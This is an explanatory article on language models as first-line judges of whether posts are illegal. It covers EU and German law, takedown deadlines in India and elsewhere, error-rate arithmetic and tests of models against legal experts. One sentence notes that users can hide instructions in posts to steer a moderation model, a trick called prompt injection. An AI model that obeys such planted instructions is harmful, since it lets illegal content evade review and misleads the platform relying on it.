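# Language models as first-line judges of legality in content moderation

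## How a language model comes to judge whether a post is legal

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules and deciding what to do about them. According to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025), platforms have used machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn to sort posts into categories, since around 2016. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that can follow written instructions, instead takes the wording of a rule together with a post and returns a verdict. Meta announced in January 2025 that LLMs would give a second opinion on some content. If the verdict takes effect before any person has looked at the post, the model makes the first-line decision, which stands unless a person or an appeal changes it.

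In the European Union, for example, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, sets out what a platform must do after someone reports a post as illegal.

### One post, from notice to appeal

In an invented case, a post on a large social network calls the members of a religious minority vermin and urges readers to drive them out of a named German town. A user in Germany believes this is incitement to hatred, a crime under section 130 of the German Criminal Code, and reports it. Such a report is called a notice, which is a message in which a user, organisation or authority tells a platform that an item is illegal.

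Article 16 of the DSA (final text, Council of the EU) requires the platform to offer an electronic form on which the user can explain why the post is illegal, give its exact location, leave a name and email address, and confirm that the report is made in good faith. The platform must then decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the user the outcome, including whether it used automated means. The DSA does not define "timely" in hours, as Husovec (2024) notes in *Fair Moderation Process*, though some other laws set deadlines.

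Article 6 gives the platform a reason to take the post down, although Article 16 does not order it to. Article 6 protects a host from liability for what its users post only if it does not know of illegal content, or acts quickly once it does. A notice creates that knowledge if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The first-line judge therefore decides only whether the illegality is plain from the post and the notice, which is a narrower question than a court would answer. EU legislators rejected a general duty to remove. According to Husovec, they feared over-removal, where platforms take down lawful content, usually because a wrongful removal harms the platform less than a missed violation.

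Suppose the platform passes the post and the text of section 130 to a language model, which returns a high score for incitement, and the platform blocks the post in Germany. With a middling score, the post might have gone to a human reviewer first, and with a low one it would have stayed up. The platform must send the user who posted it a statement of reasons, which Article 17 requires whenever a platform restricts someone's content. The statement must cite the legal or contractual ground for the decision, explain why the post falls under it and disclose any use of automated means. Both this user and the one who sent the notice can contest the outcome, and at that stage the platform may not rely on automated means alone. The DSA has no such rule for the first decision, so software can make it unaided as long as the platform discloses this.

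### Illegal where, and under whose rules

Article 3(h) of the DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, either in itself or through an activity it relates to, such as a sale. National law counts only if it is compatible with EU law. The definition covers threats, pirated films and advertisements for unlicensed services, but it does not list forbidden statements. The DSA leaves that to other laws, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Illegal content*.

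In a terms-of-service decision, the platform applies its own rules, regardless of whether the post is legal. Article 14 of the DSA allows this, provided that the platform publishes its rules and enforces them diligently and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. Much moderation concerns material that is offensive but lawful. Vargas Penagos (2024), in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, points out that the DSA gives people a right to send notices only about illegal content. Each platform decides whether they can also report posts that are merely objectionable.

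Holocaust denial can be a crime in Germany under section 130(3), while the constitution protects it in the United States. A platform whose house rules ban it can remove it in both countries. Laws also differ within the EU. In Verfassungsblog's *To Define Is Just to Define* (2024), the lawyer Franziska Mauritz imagines a French user who posts a comment about a German user on Facebook, which has its European seat in Ireland. The comment is defamatory under Hungarian and Spanish law but lawful under German, French and Irish law. Article 3(h) does not settle which law Facebook should apply, because it does not specify what ties a comment to a country, such as where the author or the person attacked lives. Mauritz concludes that the answer must come from the ordinary rules on conflicts between legal systems. If breaking any one country's law were enough to make a post illegal throughout the EU,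 the strictest country would set the limits of speech for all of them.

The remedy also depends on where a post is illegal. Husovec reads the DSA as requiring narrowly targeted action, so a platform should not remove a post worldwide just because it is illegal in one member state. However, the *German Criminal Code* (official English translation, Gesetze im Internet) applies to some section 130 material from abroad when people in Germany can see it and certain other conditions hold.

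A platform can avoid most of this by removing the post under its own rules, which are the same everywhere. Husovec expects the legal complexity to push platforms to do this, and cites a 2020 study by Ben Wagner in which about 96% of deletions were for breaches of terms of service and about 4% for legal reasons. If the network in the invented case removes the vermin post under a house rule against dehumanising speech, nobody there has decided whether the post breaks section 130, so the removal doesn't show how well the model understands German law.

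Section 130 takes some care to apply. *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, by the Berlin anti-discrimination organisation BUG, quotes an older wording that covered people who incited hatred against "segments of the population" or called for violent or arbitrary measures against them, in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace. An EU framework decision then obliged Germany to cover attacks on individual members of a group as well. Other offences also resemble section 130. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible confusions by their legal distance from the correct provision. For a section 130 post, section 111, on incitement to commit offences, is a near miss, section 166 is related but too broad, and some provisions are unrelated. If a platform rightly removes a post but cites the wrong section, the statement of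 reasons it gives the post's author is faulty.

### How the model decides

Policy-as-prompt means giving a language model the written rule in its instructions instead of training a classifier on labelled examples. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a setup in which the model receives an instruction, the policy and the content as a single text and outputs a probability that the content violates the policy. The paper's example prompt also has slots for the account's name, stated country, follower count and recent posts.

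That extra material matters for the German case. The words of a post are enough to tell whether it urges people to drive a minority out of town. But whether it is capable of disturbing the public peace depends partly on who will see it and what is happening in the town, and the model has only the information about this that the platform puts into the prompt.

Systems differ in what they output. Some return only a label. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the documentation for one open model, describes a model that outputs a single 0 or 1. Others also give their reasoning. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with the reasoning that led to it. A third kind returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of violation, and the platform sets thresholds that determine what happens to the post. It might remove posts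 that score above 0.95, send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person, and leave the rest alone.

Staff choose those numbers, and so decide who bears the risk when a post's legality is in doubt. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, where a conspiracy theory mixes factual claims with opinion, German law resolves doubt in favour of free expression unless the elements of section 130 are met. A removal threshold of 0.6 would resolve many such doubts against free expression, and one of 0.99 would let a good deal of criminal material through.

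Older tools leave less room for judgement. Hash-matching software computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files, so it finds exact copies but misses altered ones. Keyword filters look for forbidden strings of letters. In 1996, the internet provider AOL turned away residents of the English town of Scunthorpe because its filter found an obscenity inside the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*).

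Trained classifiers came next. People label thousands of posts according to guidelines, and the program learns which features go with which label. OpenAI explains that the classifier never sees the rule itself and has to infer it from the examples. A change in the rule therefore calls for new training, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) adds that relabelling the old data is often impractical. When German law had to be extended to cover attacks on individuals as well as groups, a classifier trained on the old standard would have needed new examples, whereas policy-as-prompt would have required only an edit to a sentence in the prompt.

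One annotator's mistake has little effect in a large set of labelled posts, because thousands of sound judgements outweigh it. Palla and colleagues observe that a prompt has no such protection, so its wording has to convey every nuance, and seemingly trivial changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter the output. Users can also hide instructions to the model in their posts, a trick known as prompt injection. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) lists such evasion among the reasons why policy-as-prompt is not stable enough on its own. One proposed alternative, *Case as Judge* (2026), looks up earlier cases that resemble the new post and lets those that are similar enough vote on the decision, without consulting the written rule at that point.

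Speed and cost are the other constraint. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, several model generations ago, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform it, and that the time and computing power it needs would make it hard to run on all of a platform's content. For some subjects, OpenAI itself first ran small, fast classifiers tuned to miss little, then had a slower reasoning model examine only the content they flagged.

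Newer models narrow the gap. *CoPE* (2025) describes a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that applies a written policy in under 200 milliseconds. In October 2026 the company Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and scores a post against several categories of a written policy in one pass. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* that it responds in under 50 milliseconds. Later that month, Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduced a rival model that answers many policy questions at once for roughly the price of one.

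At that speed a platform can apply its written rules to live chat. But these "decision models" are fast largely because they don't write anything. Article 17 entitles a post's author to know why the post is illegal, and a score of 0.97 for incitement does not explain that. The platform has to take the explanation from a template or have another model write it, and that explanation may not match what in the post produced the score.

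### Counting the errors

Every such system makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is lawful content that it judges illegal, and a false negative is illegal content that it judges lawful. The same terms apply to house rules, with "violating" in place of "illegal". Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. Recall is the share of all violations that the system flags. Raising the removal threshold generally improves precision and lowers recall.

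Precision also depends on how common illegal posts are among those the model receives. Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are illegal, using a model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The model catches 4,500 of the illegal posts, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 995,000 lawful ones, or 9,950. Only 31% of the 14,450 flagged posts are illegal.

If the same model receives 10,000 notices, of which 40% are well founded, it catches 3,600 of the 4,000 illegal posts and wrongly flags 60 of the 6,000 lawful ones, so its precision is 98%.

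| | Scan of all posts | Notices |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Illegal items | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Illegal items flagged | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| Lawful items flagged | 9,950 | 60 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 31% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The second result probably overstates the model's precision. A false-positive rate of 1% is plausible across all posts because most of them are things like holiday photographs and football talk. But people send notices about posts that made them angry, and the lawful posts among these are much closer to being illegal, so the model would probably flag more of them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 10% of these lawful posts, precision would fall to 86%, and at 20% it would be 75%.

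Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse guide. In the scan of a million posts, the model is right 98.96% of the time, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.5% of the time. Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, and a platform could report accuracy of about 99% even if more than two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

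Cohen's kappa deals with part of this problem. It measures the agreement between two judges, for instance a model and a lawyer, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Among the notices, the model's verdict matches the true one in 95.4% of cases. The model flags 36.6% of the items and 40% are illegal, so two judges who flagged posts at random at those rates would agree 52.7% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0.90. In the scan of all posts, chance agreement is 98.07% because nearly everything is lawful, and kappa is 0.46. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, so kappas from differently composed test sets are hard to compare.

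The mix also affects what a human check can reveal. About seven in ten flags from the full scan are wrong, so a reviewer who approves them all will soon stand out. If the 1% rate holds, only one in 61 flags from notices is wrong, and a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right 98% of the time. A platform would see a low override rate (the share of the model's decisions that a human reviewer changes) both from that reviewer and from a careful one with a good model.

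## Legal deadlines and the incentives they create

The DSA requires a "timely" decision, which leaves time for a lawyer to look at a hard case. Several other laws set a limit in hours. How much a short limit matters depends on what triggers it. Under some laws, a court or government officer has already ruled the item illegal, and the platform only has to find it and block it. Under others, the time starts when a private person complains, and the platform must itself judge the complaint before the limit expires, so only these laws give a language model a legal question to answer.

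### Clocks that start with an official order

The EU's Regulation 2021/784 on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, sets the shortest deadline. When an authority in any member state sends a hosting service a removal order, the service has one hour to take the item down or block it throughout the EU. Except in an emergency, the authority must explain the procedure to a service at least 12 hours before sending its first order. Services that persistently miss this deadline risk fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The regulation excludes material published for journalism, education, art or research, and the authority must apply that exclusion before it sends an order. The European Commission counted at least 349 orders up to the end of 2023, which is few enough for a person to read them all.

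India's limit is three hours, and it covers far more than terrorist content. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) replaced "thirty-six hours" with "within three hours" in rule 3(1)(d) of the country's IT Rules. The amendment appeared in the gazette on 10 February and took effect on 20 February, but Indian news reports in August 2026 disagreed about its status. PTI's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026) presented the shorter limits as new, although the official statement it quoted dated them to February. A day later, Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) described them as changes that the ministry had only suggested. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster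 takedown* (2026) reported that a minister had told parliament that platforms already had to comply.

The three hours begin only when the platform receives a court order or a reasoned written notice from an authorised official. This condition dates from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment Rules 2025* (2025). A police officer who issues a notice must rank at least Deputy Inspector General. An authority has therefore already ruled on the content, but it need not be a court, and the grounds can include anything that any Indian law prohibits. An older route, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, allows blocking only on specified grounds, as Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) sets out. A platform that misses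 the three-hour limit risks losing its "safe harbour", the immunity from liability for what its users post.

### Clocks that start with a complaint

The February amendment also cut the deadline for acting on some user complaints from 24 hours to two. According to Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*, these are complaints about nudity, sexual acts and impersonation, including morphed images. Platforms now have to settle other urgent complaints in 36 hours instead of 72, and general ones in seven days instead of 15. A platform therefore has two hours from a user's complaint to decide whether an account is an impostor or a parody, with no official ruling to rely on.

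In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and the platforms' duties began a year later. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty and can seek civil penalties, which were a little over $53,000 per violation in 2025. A model can recognise that a picture is intimate, but the picture doesn't show whether the person agreed to its publication, so the platform largely has to take the complainant's word.

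From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful content generally within seven days. It covered offences including incitement to hatred under section 130 of the Criminal Code. Authorities could impose fines of up to €50 million, but only for systematic failings, not for a single wrong decision. Germany repealed nearly all of the act in May 2024, when its law implementing the DSA took effect.

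The DSA sets no fixed deadline in hours, even for official orders. It allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for careless removal as well as careless inaction. In a voluntary code attached to the DSA in January 2025, large platforms promised to review within 24 hours at least two-thirds of the hate speech notices from designated monitoring groups.

| Law | Who first judges the item illegal | Limit | Main sanction | Status, December 2026 |
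|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | National authority | 1 hour | Up to 4% of turnover | Applies since June 2022 |
| India, rule 3(1)(d) | Court or authorised official | 3 hours | Loss of safe harbour | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| India, rule 3(2)(b) | Platform | 2 hours | Loss of safe harbour | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platform | 48 hours | Civil penalties | Platform duties since 19 May 2026 |
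| German NetzDG | Platform | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, otherwise about 7 days | Up to €50 million | Mostly repealed in May 2024 |
| DSA, Article 16 | Platform | None fixed ("timely") | Up to 6% of turnover | Applies in full since February 2024 |

### Why removal is the cheaper mistake

In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that contained both types of deadline. The first gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech after a user's notice, with a fine of €250,000 for each failure. Platforms would have had to apply many technical offences without a judge to ask, and the Council reasoned that these conditions could only encourage them to remove whatever people reported, illegal or not. The second gave platforms one hour to obey official orders to remove terrorist and child abuse material. The Council objected that the administration alone decided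 what was illegal, and that a platform had to comply before a court could review the order.

The Council's argument about user notices can be written as arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a reported post is illegal, L_keep the platform's cost of leaving an illegal post up, and L_remove its cost of taking a lawful one down. Leaving the post up costs p × L_keep on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × L_remove. Removal is therefore cheaper when

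p × L_keep > (1 − p) × L_remove, that is, when p > L_remove / (L_remove + L_keep).

If the two errors cost the same, the platform removes anything more likely illegal than not. If a wrongful removal costs 1 and a missed illegal post costs 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the platform takes down posts that are 98% likely to be lawful. The calculation also works backwards. A platform that removes only above a score of 0.95, as in the invented system described earlier, is acting as if a wrongful removal cost it 19 times as much as a miss. (This assumes that the score is a true probability, so that about 95% of the posts scored 0.95 are illegal.)

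At a ratio of 50 to 1, even a good model can do worse than deleting every post. In the earlier example of 10,000 notices, the model's 400 misses and 60 wrongful flags would add up to a loss of 400 × 50 + 60 = 20,060. Deleting all 10,000 posts unread gives a loss of 6,000, one for each lawful post. A model that wrongly flagged 10% of the lawful posts would have to catch more than 97.3% of the illegal ones to have a lower loss than deleting everything.

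Suppose a human reviewer costs c per post and is always right. Review is worth paying for only if c is less than both the expected cost of removing the post and the expected cost of leaving it up. If a wrongful removal costs the platform L_remove = 1, leaving an illegal post up costs L_keep = 50, and c = 0.2, the platform would have people review posts with a probability of illegality between 0.4% and 80%. The most a review can save is L_remove × L_keep / (L_remove + L_keep), which here is 0.98. Raising L_keep a hundredfold, to 5,000, raises that maximum only to 0.9998. So however large the fine for leaving illegal content up, a platform that counts only its own costs will not pay more for a review than a wrongful removal costs it. A legislator who wants careful review would have to make wrongful removals more expensive.

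Two of the laws instead reduce the legal risk of removing lawful content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful. India's February amendment added rule 2(1B), under which a platform keeps its safe harbour when it removes content in compliance with the rules, including content found by its automated tools. Wrongful removals can still lead to complaints, lost users and press coverage, but the legal part of L_remove falls close to zero.

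The figure of 50 is only an illustration. L_keep is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, and under NetzDG that chance was small for any one post. An official order changes the calculation more, because the platform faces a penalty for ignoring the order however a court might later rule on the post, so its own estimate of p hardly matters.

### How many reviewers a deadline takes

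If a violent attack or a viral deepfake brings a platform 12,000 notices at once, and each takes a reviewer ten minutes, the notices require 2,000 hours of work. Dividing that by the deadline in hours gives the number of reviewers who must be at work throughout.

| Deadline | Reviewers at work throughout |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 |
| 2 hours | 1,000 |
| 3 hours | 667 |
| 24 hours | 83 |
| 48 hours | 42 |
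| 7 days | 12 |

Suppose a platform receives 12,000 notices at once and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, which makes 2,000 hours of work. Meeting a 48-hour deadline takes 42 reviewers working round the clock, or about 126 people a day in eight-hour shifts. Meeting a three-hour deadline takes 667 reviewers, who must be available when the notices arrive and able to read the right languages. A platform with only 100 reviewers on duty has 300 hours of review time before the three-hour deadline. It can give every notice 90 seconds, or it can give 1,800 notices the full ten minutes and let software decide the other 10,200. A model that needs a fifth of a second per post can process all 12,000 in 40 minutes, even one at a time.

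The deadline matters much less when notices arrive evenly. If 12,000 came in each day at a steady rate, a platform would need about 83 reviewers at work at any time, whether the limit was three hours or 48. When notices arrive in peaks, a long limit lets the platform review some of them in quieter hours, while a short one forces it to pay for spare capacity or automate review during the peak.

Indian government figures suggest that volume alone did not force automation. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Indian agencies sent platforms roughly 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or about 1,950 a day across all platforms. At ten minutes each, 14 people on duty at all times could have read them, if the orders had been spread evenly and everyone had known every language. Because orders come in many languages and in bursts,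 some during protests, the number of people needed is several times higher, but it is still small for a company with more than 500 million Indian users.

### Did platforms over-remove?

An early test took place in India, when platforms still had to judge complaints themselves within 36 hours. For *Intermediary Liability in India* (2012), Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven online services, and six of them removed more than the notices justified. The sample was tiny and Dara had no comparison group without a deadline, so the study shows that a private complaint could easily bring down lawful content, but not how much the 36-hour deadline contributed. In 2015 the Supreme Court read the law more narrowly, so that only a court order or a government notification would oblige a platform to act. Since then, the deadline for most content in India has started only after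 such an order or notification.

NetzDG offered a much larger test, and critics had predicted mass deletion. In their first reports, covering the first half of 2018, Facebook said it had removed 362 of 1,704 reported items (21%), YouTube about 27% of some 215,000, and Twitter about 11% of some 265,000. In *Germany's NetzDG*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, William Echikson and Olivia Knodt (2018) concluded that the law had not pushed platforms to remove content before assessing it. The German government also found no sign of systematic over-removal in its 2020 evaluation.

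These removal rates rule out the extreme prediction, because a platform with a 2% threshold would have deleted nearly everything that people reported, and none did. But the rates don't show how many decisions were wrong. If only 5% of the items reported to Twitter were illegal, more than half of its removals were wrongful, whereas if 20% were illegal, it left many illegal posts up. To find out which is the case, somebody has to read a sample of the removed posts and judge them under German law.

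The reports also covered only complaints submitted through the special NetzDG form. Facebook's total was so low partly because it kept that form separate from its ordinary reporting button. In 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for publishing incomplete figures. Platforms checked most reported posts against their own rules first. Marc Liesching and colleagues (2021), in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, argued that the law worked mainly through these rules, which platforms applied so broadly that they rarely deleted a post for an offence under German law. If so, any over-removal would be recorded as terms-of-service decisions and would not appear in the NetzDG statistics.

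For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, checked which ones later disappeared, and had lawyers read the deleted ones. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on country and platform. The shares were highest in Germany, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube, which looks like strong support for the critics.

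The high share of lawful comments among those deleted in Germany is weaker evidence than it appears that NetzDG's deadline leads platforms to remove lawful speech. Page owners or the commenters themselves may have deleted some of the comments, others may have been spam, and platforms are free to ban lawful abuse. In Sweden, which had no law like NetzDG, 94.6% of the deleted comments were also lawful. The deadline could explain at most the difference of a few percentage points between the two countries, and differences in the pages sampled or in criminal law could explain it just as well.

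### India since February 2026

Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to Vengattil and Kalra (2026) in *What is Modi's automated takedown law*. That is more than 130 times as many. Surya and Usmani, in *Blocked, never told why*, calculate a 194-fold increase from the same months of 2025, when the figure was about 28,000.

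The half-year totals cannot isolate the effect of the three-hour limit on this jump, because the amendment that shortened the limit also changed rule 4(4), and both changes took effect on the same day. Rule 4(4) had asked large platforms to "endeavour to deploy" automated tools and now requires them to deploy such tools. The tools must look for, among other things, content "exactly identical" to items already removed on official orders. Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies" and not to a larger number of legal requests. But requests to Google rose too, covering more than 65,000 items in the same six months, its highest figure for India.

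Meta reports on its transparency page for India that in the second half of 2025 it restricted over 9,000 items on directions from two ministries and the national cybercrime centre, and over 22,000 under court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians. Officials and courts had therefore ruled on most of the 41,357 items one by one. In 2026 a single ruling, including a mistaken one, could reach every copy on Facebook and Instagram.

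The clearest link between the time limit and the loss of human judgement comes from a report on how Meta handles takedown orders, which India's agencies send through a government portal called Sahyog. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) cites the press freedom group RSF as saying that Meta has connected its systems to the portal to meet the limit, and that no employee reviews the requests. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) describes the same worry. If the report is right, nobody at Meta checks whether an order gives reasons and comes from an authorised officer, although both conditions must be met before the time limit starts. Iyer reports nearly 200,000 orders between March and July, while the government reports 298,000 web addresses. One order can list several addresses, which may explain the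 gap.

Lawful posts have disappeared. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party petitioned the Delhi High Court on 25 November over posts that Meta had blocked since late September. They include a birthday greeting, a photograph of somebody handing a wedding invitation to the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, and a tribute to Gandhi's father. The youth wing argues that the posts have only Gandhi's name or photograph in common. If so, the system catches much more than identical copies. A program that compares only images could treat an old photograph with a new caption as a copy, which would explain some of these blocks but hardly the one on the invitation photograph. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has also petitioned the court over two blocked reels about Supreme Court proceedings. Meta calls its system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining, and opposed the youth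 wing's petition on 3 December. The court adjourned that case to 18 January.

The petitioners chose their examples, so these cases show that errors happen but not how often. Estimating an error rate would require lawyers to review a random sample of the blocked items. The reports also don't describe a language model judging whether a post breaks Indian law. Meta describes copy detection, an older and simpler technique. The Indian experience is therefore better evidence of how a deadline affects a platform's handling of an officer's decision than of how well a model judges legality.

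The two-hour limit for complaints about nudity and impersonation would be a better test of that, since the platform has to judge those complaints itself. But Meta's total of 5.44 million restrictions covers content it had to block because of official requests or local law, and includes no separate error rate for users' complaints.

### The case for short deadlines

Some material does most of its damage early. On 15 March 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the murder of worshippers at a mosque live on Facebook. Facebook said that people viewed the video about 4,000 times before the company removed it, and that the first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. The European Commission defended its one-hour limit by arguing that terrorist content does the most harm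 in the first hours after it appears. Each further hour that someone's intimate images circulate also brings new viewers and new copies.

How much harm a removal deadline prevents depends on the platform. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu (2023) modelled this using a post's half-life, the time it takes to get half of its total engagement. They used half-lives of about 24 minutes for Twitter and 20 hours for Instagram, and found that a 24-hour limit can still reduce harm, most of all for the posts that spread furthest. On a simple exponential curve, removing an Instagram post after three hours would prevent about 90% of its engagement, and removing it after 48 hours would prevent about 19%. On Twitter, removal after three hours would prevent only about 0.5%, not counting the copies and replies a post inspires. Legal deadlines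 start with an order or a complaint, which may come long after the post.

There is also some evidence that NetzDG reduced hate. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts became less hateful after the law, and that attacks on refugees fell by about 1% for each standard deviation of local far-right Facebook use. The study measures the effect of the whole law, including its reporting duties and the threat of fines, and does not isolate the effect of the 24-hour deadline.

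The case for a short deadline also depends on the material, as the threshold formula shows when it weighs harm to society instead of losses to the platform. Leaving up an intimate image published without consent does grave harm, and taking down a lawful one usually does little, so a threshold of 2% may be about right. For a political post the two harms are much closer, and a platform that removes at 2% because of its own legal risk will delete a great deal that society would rather keep. A short deadline for a narrow category such as nonconsensual intimate images is therefore easier to defend than India's three hours for anything unlawful. Even that category has hard cases, since a false complaint can target a news photograph or an adult performer's own work.

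Much of the need for speed concerns copies, as in Christchurch, and fingerprint matching finds these within seconds once somebody has carefully judged the original. A platform can also hide a new item while a person examines it, so that a lawful post is unavailable for a few hours instead of being removed. That is reasonable for most posts, but lawful speech can also lose value when it is delayed. The day after a protest in Delhi on 10 October 2026, Instagram restricted in India a reel of a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her. People had already watched it more than 11 million times, but viewers in India who looked for it that week could not see it.

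## Tests of models against the judgments of legal experts

When a deadline pushes a platform to let software decide, users depend on the model to tell illegal posts from ones that are only offensive. Researchers test this by comparing a model's verdicts on a set of posts with labels from lawyers or people trained to apply the law. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a 2026 reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) with its reasoning switched on. Two German studies from 2026 come closest, one using older reasoning models and the other a 2026 model with its reasoning switched off. The most detailed study dates from 2025, and its models are now several generations old.

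### What section 130(1) requires

Most of the German work concerns incitement to hatred under section 130(1) of the Criminal Code, the offence in the invented case of the vermin post. A post falls under this provision only if it meets three conditions. It must attack a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person for belonging to one of these. It must do so by inciting hatred, by calling for violent or arbitrary measures, or by violating human dignity through insults, malicious slurs or defamation. It must also be suited to disturbing the public peace.

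Suppose somebody in Germany writes, "The Ruritanians in our building are loud and lazy. I wish they would move away." Ruritania is fictional, but its people would be a national group. The author attacks a few neighbours for belonging to that group, so the comment meets the condition about the group.

The post does not meet the condition about conduct. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, incitement must be capable of heightening a hostile attitude that goes beyond "mere rejection and contempt". Wishing that the neighbours would leave is only rejection, and the author does not call for any measures against them. "Loud and lazy" is rude, but it hardly denies anyone's dignity as a human being. A lawyer would call the post lawful without further analysis.

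If the author had urged the other tenants to drag the Ruritanians out that night, the post would be a call for violence. The lawyer would then have to consider the public peace.

A model that reacts to hostility towards a nationality would flag both versions. In the tests, this was the most common kind of mistake.

### Tests from 2026

Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested six models on section 130(1), including two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and GPT-5 mini, and general models such as GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The test used 1,000 German posts from a dataset that Frederike Zufall and colleagues published in 2022. Two paid lay people had answered 15 questions about each post, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a verdict. A legal expert had also reviewed about a tenth of the posts.

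Given only a one-line question about section 130(1), the models found 89% to 100% of the illegal posts, but only 28% to 37% of the posts they flagged were illegal. The scores imply that o1 caught all of the roughly 80 illegal posts and wrongly flagged about 155 of some 790 lawful ones, or one in five. These were the easier cases, because von Cossel had left out the 132 posts on which the two lay people disagreed. A first-line judge, which only has to recognise plain illegality, should do best on posts like these.

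Performance barely improved with a longer prompt that contained the statute, a definition of every condition and an instruction to reason step by step in the style of a German legal opinion. Precision rose to 49% for Mistral Large, but its recall fell from 89% to 69%. Precision stayed between 29% and 37% for the other five models. Most of the models also flagged posts about Holocaust denial, although the question concerned only section 130(1) and Holocaust denial falls under section 130(3). This would be a near miss on the scale that Sekwenz and colleagues use for wrong provisions.

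Von Cossel got much better results with a method called Rulemapping, in which a lawyer draws the statute as a tree of yes-or-no questions, the model answers each question with the help of short notes from commentaries and case law, and an ordinary program, not the model, combines the answers into a final verdict. Building and refining the tree took seven to eight hours. Precision rose to between 80% and 86% for Mistral Large, GPT-4o and o1, with recall between 82% and 89%. The other models did worse, with DeepSeek V3 still flagging too many posts and GPT-5 mini finding only 14% of the illegal ones.

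These gains are somewhat less convincing because von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group in Berlin, which shares the method's name. A rule also combined the lay people's separate answers into verdicts, so the answer key was made in much the same way as the system's output. The check against the expert is independent of that rule, but it covers only 102 posts, nine of them illegal. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 22 of the 93 lawful posts with the long prompt and five with the tree, which supports von Cossel's case. GPT-5 mini with the tree found none of the nine illegal posts and was still 90% accurate.

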